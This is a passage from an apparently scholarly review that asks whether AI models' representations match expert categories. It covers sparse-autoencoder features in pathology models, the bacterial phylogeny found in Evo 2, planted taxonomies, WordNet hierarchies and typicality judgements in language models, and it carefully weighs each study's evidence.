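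A high score for one class was a reliable sign that a feature made sense to the pathologists, but a low score was little evidence that it didn't, since the tool had found only 50 of the 82 labelled features they accepted.

Hossain and colleagues also report that the pathologists judged 82 per cent of all panels monosemantic. This is lower than 82 out of 88, so the study must have included other panels or counted them differently. The panels covered a tiny part of the dictionary, so unless they were a random sample, the figure doesn't carry over to the remaining features.

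Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, worked on a much larger scale. They trained an SAE called PICASSO on Virchow2's representations of more than 120 million patches, covering 32 types of cancer. About 10,000 of its features were active on more than one patch in a thousand. Two pathologists described what the patches that activated a feature most strongly had in common. The researchers also built an image generator that turns a representation back into a picture of tissue, so they could increase one feature, hold the others fixed, and show the pathologists how the picture changed. Increasing a feature for lymphocytes, a type of immune cell, made more lymphocytes appear.

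Features can differ in these pictures even when the patches that activate them most strongly look alike. Two features seemed to show hobnailing, in which tumour cells bulge into the hollow centre of a gland. Increasing one changed the glands and the surrounding tissue, while increasing the other mainly changed the cells lining the gland. However, the generator learned from real tissue, so it may also add things that usually occur alongside the feature being increased. Increasing another feature increased both lymphocytes and tumour cells, so that feature might represent the mixture or only one of the two.

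The pathologists confirmed that the features matched recognisable forms of tissue. Their confirmation is weaker evidence than Histoscope's blinded judgements, because the researchers asked them to find a common pattern in each set of patches, and experts who look for a pattern often find one.

PICASSO's features do not correspond one to one with pathologists' terms. Kim and colleagues identified ten features for lymphocytes and five for tissue folds, which are artefacts of slide preparation and not part of any diagnostic scheme. Folds can still mislead a model. When the researchers trained a classifier on data in which folds occurred with normal tissue, then tested it on data in which they occurred with tumours, it detected only 61 per cent of the tumours. Setting the fold features to zero raised this to 95 per cent without retraining, so these features were useful even though they matched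 no diagnosis.

The two hobnailing features were the most influential in a model that predicts mutations in EGFR, a gene that doctors test when choosing lung cancer drugs. Across 530 patients, their correlations with the mutation were 0.19 and 0.33, and the stronger one accounts for only about 11 per cent of the variation. Hobnailing is an established term, so the features do not represent a new form of tissue. Kim and colleagues believe nobody had connected it with the mutation before, and say the link needs confirming in other patients.

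Kim and colleagues also compared 14 types of cancer by their features. Colon and rectal cancers had similar profiles, as did ovarian and uterine cancers, which arise from related tissue. Two kidney cancers had distinct profiles, which fits the view that they start in different parts of the kidney's filtering tubes. So the profiles seem to follow the tissue of origin more than the organ, as a pathologist would expect. But they compared the profiles by eye, on a chart limited to features that varied strongly between cancer types. Limiting the chart this way makes the types look more distinct.

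According to Zafeiriou and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also combined sparse features with expert interpretation, and did so to describe tissue region by region.

### Features trained on pathologists' outlines

In the studies above, pathologists interpreted features after an SAE had found them. Zafeiriou and colleagues instead started from structures that pathologists already name when they assign Gleason patterns. These structures include cribriform glands (sheets of tumour cells with round holes, pattern 4) and cords (rows of tumour cells that form no glands, pattern 5).

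The outlines of these structures came from *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* (Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues, 2025). Of the study's 54 pathologists, 47 marked structures on 1,015 small cores of prostate tissue, with three working independently on each core. All three could see an earlier Gleason score for the core but were free to disagree with it. Even with this shared guidance, agreement (Fleiss' kappa) on whether a core contained a given Gleason pattern ranged from 0.23 to 1.00 across groups of three.

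Mittmann and colleagues trained a network to find the structures and derive the Gleason patterns from them. Its maps of the patterns had a Dice score (F1 applied to areas) of 0.713, compared with 0.691 for a network that predicted the patterns directly. Using the pathologists' finer vocabulary did not reduce accuracy.

Zafeiriou and colleagues used the outlines to attach names to features. They first trained an SAE with 2,048 features on prostate biopsies, without labels. They then continued its training to reduce the sum

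R₁ + R₂ + 4P + 3G.

R₁ and R₂ are the SAE's errors in reconstructing the representations of the cores and of the original biopsies, respectively. P is the error in predicting what share of the three pathologists marked each structure. G is the expected share of open gates. Each gate is an adjustable switch that lets one feature contribute to the prediction of one structure. Nine structures and 2,048 features give 18,432 gates, and the penalty on open gates forces the system to predict each structure from a few features. A feature received the name of a structure if its gate for that structure was more than half open at the end.

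Three of the nine structures had too few outlines to model reliably, so the table shows only the other six. Some features belong to more than one structure. Counting each feature once, 69 have names and the other 1,979 have none.

| Structure | Gleason pattern | Named features | AUROC | Features most specific to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formed glands | 3 | 16 | 0.92 | 16 of 16 |
| Cribriform glands | 4 | 24 | 0.90 | 20 of 24 |
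| Poorly formed and fused glands | 4 | 17 | 0.76 | 10 of 17 |
| Cords | 5 | 15 | 0.95 | 14 of 15 |
| Solid groups of cells | 5 | 12 | 0.94 | 3 of 12 |
| Comedonecrosis (dead cells inside a tumour) | 5 | 5 | 0.72 | 1 of 5 |

The AUROC measures how well the summed activations of the named features locate the structure, on cores from pathologists whose outlines were not used in that training run. For the last column, the researchers identified the structure most strongly associated with each feature by comparing how often pathologists marked a structure where the feature was active with how often they marked it overall. By this measure, four of the five comedonecrosis features were more strongly associated with another structure. Comedonecrosis and solid groups share most of their features with cords, because the three often occur together in the outlines. The feature names are therefore more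 reliable for some structures than for others.

The researchers adjusted the SAE itself until its features predicted the outlines, so the table is more like a probe result than a list of discovered categories. It shows that the foundation model's representations contain enough information to locate these structures with a few features.

The named features did work on tissue from another hospital. Zafeiriou and colleagues applied the cribriform features, without retraining, to biopsies from there whose cribriform labels they had not used before. The features had an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.822 for a separate network trained on the same outlines. On patches of pattern 4 alone, where the features had to distinguish cribriform glands from similar-looking tumour, their AUROC was 0.789. These estimates are imprecise because the test images came from only 21 patients, and the 95 per cent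 interval around 0.849 runs from 0.72 to 0.98.

Sparse features also affected how well grading transferred between hospitals. On biopsies from the hospital that supplied the training data, a grading network using the 2,048 features had an average Dice score of 0.728, slightly below the 0.742 of a matched network using the original representations. On the other hospital's biopsies, the network using sparse features scored 0.035 higher for pattern 4 and 0.068 higher for pattern 5.

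### Removing the named features

The main grading network received all 2,048 features and could have graded tissue without using the named ones. To test this, Zafeiriou and colleagues set the named features of one Gleason pattern to zero and counted how many pieces of tissue the network still assigned to that pattern. For comparison, they did the same with 20 random sets of unnamed features, each set the same size as the named one and active about as often.

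| Pattern | Features removed | Change on all 506 test slides | Change on 100 slides | Random sets on the same 100 slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −98% | −98% | −10% to +11% |
| 4 | 34 | −49% | −54% | −8% to +12% |
| 5 | 20 | −90% | −88% | −15% to +31% |

For each pattern, removing the named features had a far larger effect than removing any of the random sets. This is good evidence that the grading network depends on the named features, which a probe alone could not have shown.

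The random sets were an imperfect control because they matched the named features in how often they were active, but not in how strongly. The 69 named features are 3.4 per cent of the dictionary, yet they account for a median of 42 per cent of the total activation in tumour tissue. Part of the effect might therefore come from removing so much of the signal. If this were the main reason, the network should have become worse at detecting every pattern. But after the features for well-formed glands were removed, it assigned 52 per cent more tissue to pattern 4 and 19 per cent more to pattern 5. Evidently the network used those features to distinguish pattern 3 from the higher patterns.

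About half of the pattern 4 predictions survived. Pattern 4 is the broadest of the three, and one of its structures, the glomeruloid gland, was among those with too few outlines. The rest of the network's evidence must have come from unnamed features.

The effects of single structures are harder to interpret. Removing the five comedonecrosis features eliminated 65 per cent of pattern 5 predictions, but this is weak evidence about comedonecrosis because most of those features also represent cords. The whole test also used a grading network trained on features that the outlines had already altered. Other systems built on the same foundation model may use the tissue differently.

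### Matching features to cell types

Gleason patterns describe how tumour cells are arranged. Tissue can also be described by the types of cell in it, which differ in the genes they use. Plasma cells, for example, use the genes MZB1, JCHAIN and SDC1 much more than most other cells do. Xenium records the positions of individual RNA molecules on the same slice of tissue that the laboratory stains. *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models* (Vilars, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) uses such data to construct BioScore, which measures how closely a model's features follow 52 cell identities, including plasma cells, fat cells and ovarian cancer cells.

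A feature can match gene expression well but a diagnostic scheme badly. For example, a feature that tracked lymphocytes would be active in inflamed tissue and around many tumours, so it would score low for any single bowel diagnosis. But it could closely match a map of lymphocyte gene expression.

The researchers used 27 tissue sections from 13 organs, divided into 112,056 patches. For each patch and identity, they divided the amount of RNA from each of the identity's marker genes by the amount expected, then averaged the logarithms of these ratios to get a score. A score of 2 means the markers are roughly four times as abundant as expected, and negative scores count as zero.

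They then trained an SAE for each of 11 models, without labels. Eight were pathology models, and the other three, CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3, were trained on everyday images. The SAEs had between 6,144 and 20,480 features. Having more features makes a chance match more likely, so the researchers clustered each SAE's features into 3,000 groups to give every model the same number of candidates.

The quality of the match between a group g and an identity s is

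Q(g, s) = ρ(g, s) − 3U(g, s).

Here ρ(g, s) is the correlation across patches between the group's share of the total activation and the identity's score. U is a penalty for following other cell types:

U(g, s) = √(average of [ρ(g, s′) − ρ(s, s′) × ρ(g, s)]₊²).

The average runs over the other identities s′ found in the same sections, and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. The product ρ(s, s′) × ρ(g, s) accounts for cell types often occurring together. For example, plasma cells tend to be near B cells, so even a group that responded only to plasma cells would correlate somewhat with B cells. The penalty applies only to correlation beyond this expected amount.

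Suppose that plasma cells have a correlation of 0.5 with B cells and 0.2 with T cells, that there are no other identities, and that two groups compete to represent plasma cells:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with plasma cells | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Correlation with B cells: expected, observed | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.35, 0.45 |
| Correlation with T cells: expected, observed | 0.12, 0.14 | 0.14, 0.24 |
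| Penalty U | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Quality Q | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Group A is the better match. Group B follows plasma cells more closely, but it also follows the other two types more than their overlap with plasma cells explains. BioScore averages the best Q for each identity, giving equal weight to five classes of identity so that the 31 immune identities don't dominate.

### How to read the scores

The pathology models scored between 0.299 and 0.371, and the natural-image models between 0.214 and 0.232. All 24 comparisons between a pathology model and a natural-image model were statistically significant. The top six pathology models were within 0.017 of one another, so their order means little.

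To check the ranking, Vilars and colleagues trained supervised probes to predict the gene-based scores for the 27 identities that were clearly present in at least two sections. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.82, with 50 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order and 5 in opposite orders. Some of this agreement was easy to achieve, since 24 of the pairs compare a pathology model with a natural-image model. Among the eight pathology models alone, tau was 0.71. The two methods agreed much less about single identities. For a typical identity, the rank correlation between their orderings of the pathology models was only 0.26 according to the paper's detailed results, although its text gives 0.33.

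The level of a BioScore depends on choices that have no single right answer, so a score of 0.37 does not mean that a model represents 37 per cent of cell types. The researchers set the weight of the penalty to 3 because, at about that value, nearly every identity had a separate matching group. Without the penalty, the average over the 11 models would have been 0.38 instead of 0.32, with almost the same ranking. With patches half as wide, the highest score fell to about 0.31 and UNI2 replaced Virchow as the top model.

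On the 27 shared identities, Virchow's matched groups had an average correlation of 0.37 with the gene-based scores, while a probe on the same model reached 0.54. The representations therefore contain more information about cell types than any single group captures. The real difference may be larger, because the researchers tested each probe on sections held out from its training but chose and scored each group on the same patches.

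The natural-image models reached about 60 per cent of Virchow's score without special training on tissue, so any good image model may capture much of what BioScore measures, perhaps through the density and texture of cells. All 11 models had been trained on some kind of image, so the comparison doesn't show how well a network with random weights would score. In Khaous and Wisniewski's study of vowels, such networks scored surprisingly well.

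### Which cell types the models follow

Individual cell types differed widely from the average. For the hormone-producing islet cells of the pancreas, the matched groups had a mean correlation of 0.57 in pathology models and 0.09 in natural-image models. Both kinds of model tracked T cells, fat cells and ovarian cancer cells well. Neither tracked mast cells or three other immune cell identities, for which even the pathology models had mean correlations of 0.02 to 0.04. Vilars and colleagues suspect that many immune cells are too small and scattered to have much influence on the representation of a whole patch.

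BioScore's result for T cells conflicts with *Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model* (Le et al., 2025), which found single features in a pathology model that tracked the numbers of plasma cells and lymphocytes, but found none in a model trained on natural images. BioScore supports this finding for plasma cells, where the correlations were 0.34 to 0.59 for pathology models and 0.17 to 0.25 for the others. For T cells, which are lymphocytes, the ranges overlapped, at 0.51 to 0.73 and 0.52 to 0.65. The two studies used different measures, cell counts in the earlier one and RNA in BioScore. T cells also gather in dense clusters, which even a model never trained on tissue may be able to detect.

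Results for single identities can also vary between SAEs. For CHIEF, the lowest-scoring pathology model, the quality score for islet cells ranged from 0.14 to 0.43 across random seeds, while the overall BioScore ranged only from 0.29 to 0.32.

The choice of identities limits the conclusions further. Vilars and colleagues started with published marker genes and kept only the sets that Xenium could measure and that were clearly present in their tissue. More than half of the final identities are immune cells, because the standard Xenium panels focus on immune genes. Fibroblasts and liver cells are missing because no panel included their main markers.

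The researchers also merged identities whose maps were too similar. For example, one set of markers for the lining of body cavities matched the same areas as the markers for ovarian cancer, so they kept only the cancer markers. This step could have produced from 24 to 93 groups of markers, depending on how similar two maps had to be before they were merged. A pathologist then checked that the final maps made sense on the stained tissue. The list of cell types therefore depends partly on judgement, unlike the RNA measurements.

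Of the 52 identities, 25 were clearly concentrated in at most one tissue section. A group could match one of these by responding to something else about a single slide, such as the organ it came from. BioScore is therefore better suited to comparing models on this list than to estimating how much of cell biology a model represents. It also cannot test for structures such as cribriform glands, because these are arrangements of tumour cells rather than a cell type with its own marker genes.

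## Hierarchies: the tree of life and the classes of words

A model can sort animals into the right species without having a taxonomy of them. If it placed its cluster of bats nearer to the swallows than to the dogs, it would match the bottom level of the zoologists' tree but not the levels above. A model has the taxonomy only if its representations branch in roughly the same order as the tree. People also use taxonomies to reason, and expect what they learn about one bird to be more likely to hold for other birds than for whales. A model with a taxonomy should generalise in a similar way.

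Biology is a good field for testing whether learned representations match the branching of an expert taxonomy, because biologists can estimate how distantly two species are related as well as which groups they belong to.

### Bacteria in Evo 2

The Genome Taxonomy Database (GTDB) arranges bacteria in a tree of descent based on differences in 120 genes. The evolutionary distance between two species is the total length of the branches that connect them. Researchers have to supply heights for most expert schemes, but not for this tree, because it already has branch lengths.

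Evo 2, a foundation model from the Arc Institute, learned to predict the next letter of DNA from about 9 trillion letters, drawn from all domains of life. Recognising the species early in a sequence could improve its later predictions, so training might lead it to represent species and their relationships. In Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025), researchers at the company, which builds tools for examining AI models, looked for such a representation in more than 2,400 species of bacteria:

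1. For each species, they picked random regions of 4,000 letters that together covered about 5 per cent of the genome.
2. They ran each region through Evo 2 and recorded the activations at layer 24 of 32, where probes for taxonomic groups had worked best.
3. They averaged the activations over the last 2,000 letters of every region, which gave one representation per species.
4. They linked each species to its 27 nearest neighbours, measured by the angle between representations. With fewer links per species, the network would have fallen into separate pieces.
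5. They found the shortest path through the network between every two species and added up the angles along it.

The random regions are important because if the researchers had used the same gene from every species, close relatives would have had nearly identical sequences, and therefore nearly identical activations, whatever the model had learned. The path distance is measured along the curved manifold on which the species lie.

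Path distance rose roughly in line with evolutionary distance, except among the most distant pairs. Nearly all of those distant pairs included a member of the Mycoplasmatales, an order of bacteria with very small genomes and no cell walls. Goodfire suggests the network of neighbours may not capture this group well.

The researchers then looked for a flat subspace, where they would not have to measure distances along a curve. They trained a linear map to reduce each representation to a few numbers, so that the angles between species matched the evolutionary distances. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.98, and the subspace contained about 70 per cent of the variation among the representations. Because the map, like a probe, was trained on the expert tree, the result shows that the distances can be recovered from Evo 2, but not that they are its most prominent feature.

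To test the map on unfamiliar bacteria, the researchers left out about 20 whole branches of the tree, containing a fifth of the species, and trained it on the rest. The correlation for the missing branches was about 0.9. When they left out species that did not form whole branches, the map did as well as on its training data. Most of those species probably had close relatives in the training set, so the 0.9 is the better guide to how far the result generalises.

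A small team repeated the study in four and a half days, using 2,458 species, and described the outcome in *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026). The trends had the same direction but were much weaker:

| Correlation with evolutionary distance | Goodfire | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Direct distance between representations (rank correlation) | 0.80 | 0.105 |
| Path distance | 0.78 | 0.379 |
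| Ten-dimensional subspace | 0.98 | 0.504 |

Both subspace figures come from species used in training, so they are comparable, although the replication team describes its 0.98 as a result on held-out branches. The team's main explanation for the difference is that its species came from three files of Evo 2's training data and may have covered the tree unevenly. The team also mentions taking five samples per genome. If each sample was a single region, the five would cover only about half a per cent of a typical bacterial genome, and the averages would be noisier than Goodfire's. The existence of the pattern is therefore better established than its strength.

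### Descent or genomic style

Sampling random regions rules out the comparison of similar genes as an explanation, but it doesn't rule out patterns that run through a whole genome. Bacterial genomes differ in how often the letters G and C appear, in which three-letter codons they favor for the same amino acid, and in the frequencies of four-letter strings. Goodfire compares these patterns to an author's writing style. It found that genome-wide counts of strings of up to four letters predicted a species' position in the ten-dimensional subspace with a correlation of about 0.9.

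The genomes of related species tend to share a style, so a model that recognised only style would still recover much of the tree. It would make mistakes where unrelated bacteria had evolved similar styles. For instance, many bacteria that live inside other cells have shrunken genomes that have independently become rich in A and T.

The 0.9 correlation leaves about a fifth of the variation unexplained, so it does not prove that Evo 2 represents only style. Researchers could make the missing comparison by predicting evolutionary distances from the string counts alone, on the same held-out branches, and seeing whether Evo 2 does better.

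Such a comparison has gone badly for DNA models on other tasks. Civale, Bagdanov and Magi (2026), in *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition*, tested five of them on 57 classification problems, such as recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell begins to read a gene. Classifiers given only the frequencies of six-letter strings beat classifiers given the embeddings of a small version of Evo 2 on 52 of the 57 problems. Adding those embeddings to the frequencies made the average result worse. Embeddings from another model, NTv3, did improve on the frequencies alone in 46 problems.

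None of the 57 problems concerned descent, so they don't settle what the tree in Evo 2 consists of. But Civale and colleagues also used a test that could. They shuffled each sequence so that its composition, meaning the count of every six-letter string, stayed the same while the longer order changed. NTv3's results got clearly worse, which shows that it had used the longer order. The researchers did not report this test for Evo 2. If someone shuffled Goodfire's genome regions in the same way and the tree survived intact, composition alone would be enough to explain the tree.

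The expert taxonomy may also have reached Evo 2 as text. *OpenGenome2*, which describes its training data, mentions phylogenetic tags in the prepared sequences. NVIDIA's *Config*, which documents code for preparing such data, shows a lineage from domain to species and a default spacing of 131,072 letters between tags. The replication found tags with GTDB's classification in the data for a later stage of training, and removed such tags from its test sequences so that the input would not contain the answer.

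NVIDIA's *Evo2 Recipe* has an option to leave the tags out of the loss, the error a model is scored on. A model trained that way would not learn to write the tags, but it could still learn what kind of DNA tends to follow each one. The tags contain the nested groups but not the branch lengths, so Evo 2 cannot simply have copied the distances. Even so, because the training data included the tags, the result is not clear evidence of a taxonomy emerging from raw data. A comparison with the same model trained without tags would show how much they contributed.

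### Right distances, wrong tree

Even if style and tags played no part, distances between representations could correlate almost perfectly with distances in a tree and still imply a different branching order.

Suppose that species A and B are each other's closest relatives, and so are C and D. A and C have changed little, so each has a branch of length 1. B and D have changed quickly, and each has a branch of length 10. A middle branch of length 1 separates the two pairs. The distance from A to B is then 1 + 10 = 11, and the distance from A to C is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. A model computes slightly different distances:

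| Pair | True distance | Model's distance |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 11 | 12 |
| C and D | 11 | 12 |
| A and C | 3 | 2 |
| B and D | 21 | 20 |
| A and D | 12 | 12 |
| B and C | 12 | 12 |

No distance is off by more than 1, and the correlation is 0.99. To find the branching order, a program can add up the distances for each of the three ways of dividing four species into two pairs. The correct division has the smallest sum, because the other two cross the middle branch twice:

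| Division | True sum | Model's sum |
|---|---|---|
| A with B, C with D | 22 | 24 |
| A with C, B with D | 24 | 22 |
| A with D, B with C | 24 | 24 |

The model's distances fit a tree exactly, but in that tree the two slow species, A and C, are closest relatives. The normalised Robinson–Foulds distance between the two trees is 1, the worst possible score. The long branches to B and D produce most of the variation in the distances, and therefore most of the correlation, but the branching order depends only on the short middle branch.

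A correlation of 0.98 over millions of pairs of bacteria could hide many such errors. Goodfire's researchers compared distances but did not build a tree from them, so their results don't show whether Evo 2 represents the branching order correctly.

In *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models*, Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues (2025) built trees from the embeddings of protein language models. These models learn from chains of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, usually by predicting missing or following ones. The researchers calculated the straight-line distances between the embeddings of related proteins, then used a standard program to join neighbours step by step into a tree. They compared the results with 1,533 trees from published studies (TreeBase) and 9,586 trees of gene families (TreeFam). The table gives normalised Robinson–Foulds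 distances, where lower values mean a closer match.

| Method | TreeBase | TreeFam |
|---|---|---|
| Classical alignment and tree building | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Phyla, a model trained on evolutionary distances | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Counting positions that differ | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Seven versions of protein language models | 0.77–0.86 | 0.67–0.82 |
| Evo 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

On TreeBase, all the language models did worse than a baseline that counts differences. On TreeFam, six of the seven beat this baseline, so the paper's general claim that they fail to do so is true only for TreeBase. The classical method was far ahead on TreeFam, but the comparison probably favours it because biologists build most reference trees with related methods.

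Phyla, the researchers' own model, processes many proteins together. It is trained on sets of four proteins, using the sums from the four-species example, to make the correct division's sum the smallest. When Ektefaie and colleagues trained the same network to fill in missing amino acids instead, its scores worsened to 0.83 and 0.79. For this small network, predicting sequences was a poor way to learn the branching order.

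Evo 2's score of 0.84 is compatible with Goodfire's 0.98. The benchmark used single proteins, which contain much less information about a species than an average over many genome regions, and it used the embeddings directly, without a subspace trained on a tree. The embeddings might encode the branching order in a form that straight-line distances don't capture. An earlier version of the paper, *Sequence Modeling Is Not Evolutionary Reasoning*, concluded that evolutionary reasoning does not emerge from large-scale sequence modelling. The published title limits the claim to standard usage, and the evidence does not support a broader one.

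So the data show that Evo 2 did more than match similar genes, and the results on held-out branches make it unlikely that the subspace is only an artefact of fitting. They don't show whether Evo 2 represents more than style, how much of its representation comes from the tags, or whether it has the branches in the right order.

### A planted tree

Some of these uncertainties disappear if researchers invent the taxonomy themselves. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) made up eight entities, such as "bisder" and "ruper", and arranged them in a tree of two groups of four, each made of two pairs. The members of each group shared invented properties, and so did the members of each pair, so paired entities had the most in common. The groups and pairs had no names, so a model could discover them only from which entities shared properties.

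The researchers wrote these facts as ordinary sentences and mixed them into the normal training text of two families of open language models, Pythia and OLMo 2, where they made up about 2 to 4 per cent of the tokens. After this training, a clustering program recovered the whole tree from the representations of the eight names in an OLMo 2 model with a billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and nearly all of it in a smaller Pythia model. Eight items can be arranged in such a tree in 315 ways, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck. The same program did not recover the tree from the models before this training, which rules out an accidental resemblance between the names. The published trees come from a single run.

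Sobotka and colleagues also tested whether the models reasoned along the tree. During training, bisder had one extra property, which the sentences never mentioned for ruper, the other member of its pair. The researchers measured the probability that a model gave to this property for ruper, and compared it with the probabilities for properties that the model had learned for more distant entities:

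advantage = log p(relative's property | ruper) − average of log p(distant entity's property | ruper)

If the first probability were 0.02 and each of the others 0.01, the advantage would be 0.69. In the experiments the advantage was positive, so the models extended a property to a close relative more readily than to a distant one. The advantage vanished when the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text, which left nothing to indicate which entities belonged together. A model trained only to predict the next token can therefore learn a taxonomy from patterns of shared properties, without being given category names or a description of the tree.

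The planted tree was small and perfectly regular, and its facts appeared in every training batch for 5,000 steps. Real taxonomies have exceptions and overlapping groups. Sobotka and colleagues expect these to weaken the effect without reversing it, but they haven't tested that.

Larger models generalised along the tree less strongly than smaller ones trained on the same text. They memorised the separate facts faster, which may have reduced the pressure to represent what the entities had in common. A larger model therefore won't necessarily match an expert tree better. More training on ordinary text beforehand did help models generalise along the tree.

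The structure also faded once training on the invented sentences stopped. Models that had learned the first tree were worse at learning a second tree that regrouped the same eight names than models that had never seen the first. Biologists revise their classifications too, so a model trained on decades of biology might retain traces of ones they have abandoned.

### Nouns and WordNet

The usual reference for real words is WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns by class inclusion, with dog under canine and canine under mammal. Sobotka and colleagues cite Nava and Wyart (2026), who argue that the hierarchical arrangement of concepts in language models comes from which words occur together. This explanation resembles the one from genomic style, but it is a weaker objection here. Words for similar animals appear in similar sentences largely because the animals share properties, and the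 planted tree consisted only of shared properties.

In one study, further training with images hardly changed how language models arranged nouns, even though related animals such as dogs and wolves look alike. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) compared seven pairs of models. Each pair was a language model trained only on text and a vision-language model built from it by further training with images. The study used RSA to compare the similarities between nouns in each model with the closeness of the same nouns in WordNet. The correlation was between 0.38 and 0.43 for both kinds of model, and the two models in each pair correlated with each other at 0.95 or more.

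A correlation of about 0.4 seems low, given that most of the models did well on direct questions such as whether a cat is an animal. Part of the gap may come from WordNet. Its measure of closeness counts the links between two nouns as equal steps, and some of its placements are odd. Qin and colleagues excluded cases such as "bubble", which WordNet classes as a kind of ball, when they prepared questions for another test. It is hard to know what correlation to expect without a figure for how closely people's judgements of similarity follow WordNet.

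The two kinds of model did differ in how well they used the hierarchy. Qin and colleagues wrote descriptions of scenes and asked questions in which a broader term replaced the original noun. If a description mentioned a dog on a surfboard, a question might ask whether the scene contained any mammals. To get credit, a model also had to correctly answer four versions with an unrelated category, such as fruit. The vision-language model did better in six of the seven pairs, although the test contained no images. Most of these models scored close to chance without the descriptions, so they had not simply memorised the answers.

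The researchers conclude that training with images improves how models use taxonomic knowledge more than it improves the knowledge itself. The vision-language model they studied most closely also tended to be more accurate where the members of a category look alike, as horses and other equines do. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, but it shows a limit of comparing distances, since judged by RSA alone, the two models in a pair would have seemed equally good.

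### Which levels survive training

The vision-language models in that comparison started from language models that already contained the hierarchy. An image classifier has to learn it from pictures and labels, and the labels usually come from one level of a taxonomy. Sevetlidis (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, worked out that a network must keep apart inputs that call for different answers to do its task, but may merge all others. For example, a network that names families of animals needs to distinguish cats from dogs, but could discard every difference between a lion and a tiger.

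Whether it does so depends partly on how much room it has. Sevetlidis took photographs of 277 species, from 106 genera and 40 families, from iNaturalist, a collection of pictures of wild organisms. The networks all started from one that had already learned to classify everyday photographs. Sevetlidis trained them further on family, genus or species labels, with representations of either 512 numbers (wide) or 64 (narrow). Linear probes then tried to read all three levels from each network. The table gives their accuracy:

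| Further training | Family | Genus | Species |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.746 | 0.624 | 0.462 |
| Family labels, wide | 0.789 | 0.618 | 0.429 |
| Family labels, narrow | 0.823 | 0.517 | 0.315 |
| Genus labels, wide | 0.772 | 0.699 | 0.491 |
| Species labels, wide | 0.781 | 0.677 | 0.542 |
| Species labels, narrow | 0.769 | 0.666 | 0.515 |

Probe accuracy for each level was highest in a network trained on labels from that level. In the narrow network trained on families, species accuracy fell to 0.315, well below its starting value. It fell much less in the wide network trained on the same labels. The two networks classified families about equally well, so family accuracy alone did not show that the narrow one had lost far more information about the lower levels.

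After the network had trained on a flat list of species labels, a probe could identify the family with an accuracy of 0.781. The starting network had already reached 0.746, so most of the family information came from earlier training, and training on the species labels mainly preserved it.

These results come from one type of network and from linear probes only. The gap between the wide and narrow networks also appeared when Sevetlidis gave the probe the correct family and limited its choices to that family's species. Its accuracy was 0.498 for the wide network trained on families and 0.366 for the narrow one, compared with 0.625 for the wide network trained on species. An image model that groups animals by family but mixes up the species within each one may therefore do so because of the labels or the width its designers chose, even when the photographs show the differences clearly.

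## Similarity and typicality: agreement inside and between categories

A language model could group all the birds together, as people do, and still treat the penguin as the most typical bird and the robin as a marginal one. A test of category boundaries would not detect this, or measure how close categories are to each other. Researchers therefore compare models with people's judgements of typicality and similarity. Nearly all of these are lay people's judgements of everyday objects, so they test how human-like a model's categories are, which may differ from how well those categories match an expert taxonomy.

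### Typicality in language models

Shani and colleagues took 1,049 everyday items from three psychology studies of the 1970s, two by Rosch and one by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg. The items belong to 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, and people had rated how typical each item was of its category. Shani's team ran k-means on each model's embeddings, with as many clusters as there were human categories.

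The average AMI was about 0.45 for static embeddings and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models 100 times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe, two older models that produce only static embeddings, scored close to the best layers of modern models. Some of the gain from 0.45 to 0.55 may come from choosing the best of many layers after scoring them all.

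These levels are uncertain because the paper's appendix lists far lower AMI scores for static embeddings, none above 0.29. The same table includes negative NMI values, which are impossible, so the table may be faulty.

To test typicality, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between each item and the name of its category, such as "robin" and "bird", and correlated it with the human ratings. The table shows rank correlations for some of the static embeddings:

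| Model | Rosch 1973 (48 items) | Rosch 1975 (552 items) | McCloskey and Glucksberg (449 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's text encoder | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Most models, including nearly all those that generate text, scored below 0.2. Scores were usually lower at the layer that best separated the categories. On the 552 items, CLIP's text encoder fell from 0.32 to 0.06 and BERT-large from 0.28 to 0.15. A layer that distinguishes birds from furniture well may therefore be a poor guide to which birds are most typical.

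The exceptions show that text alone can convey a fair amount about typicality, since Word2Vec learned only from which words occur together. The measure may also miss some of what the other models represent. People write different sentences about birds in general than about robins, so "robin" could be central among the bird words without being close to the word "bird". The caption of the paper's table describes a comparison with the centre of the cluster instead of the category name, which leaves some doubt about which comparison the researchers made.

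In a follow-up, *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) confirmed the weak typicality result and tested whether SAE features would do better. They compared two words by dividing the number of features active for both by the number active for either. The correlation with human typicality was close to zero for most categories, and the best AMI was lower than with ordinary embeddings. Their main results come from a very small model, Gemma 3 270M, and their measure ignores how strongly each feature is active, which one might expect to reflect typicality.

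Bolik and colleagues also found that adding an adjective to a noun switched off some of the noun's features. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so active features don't reliably indicate which categories an item belongs to.

### Do models compress more than people?

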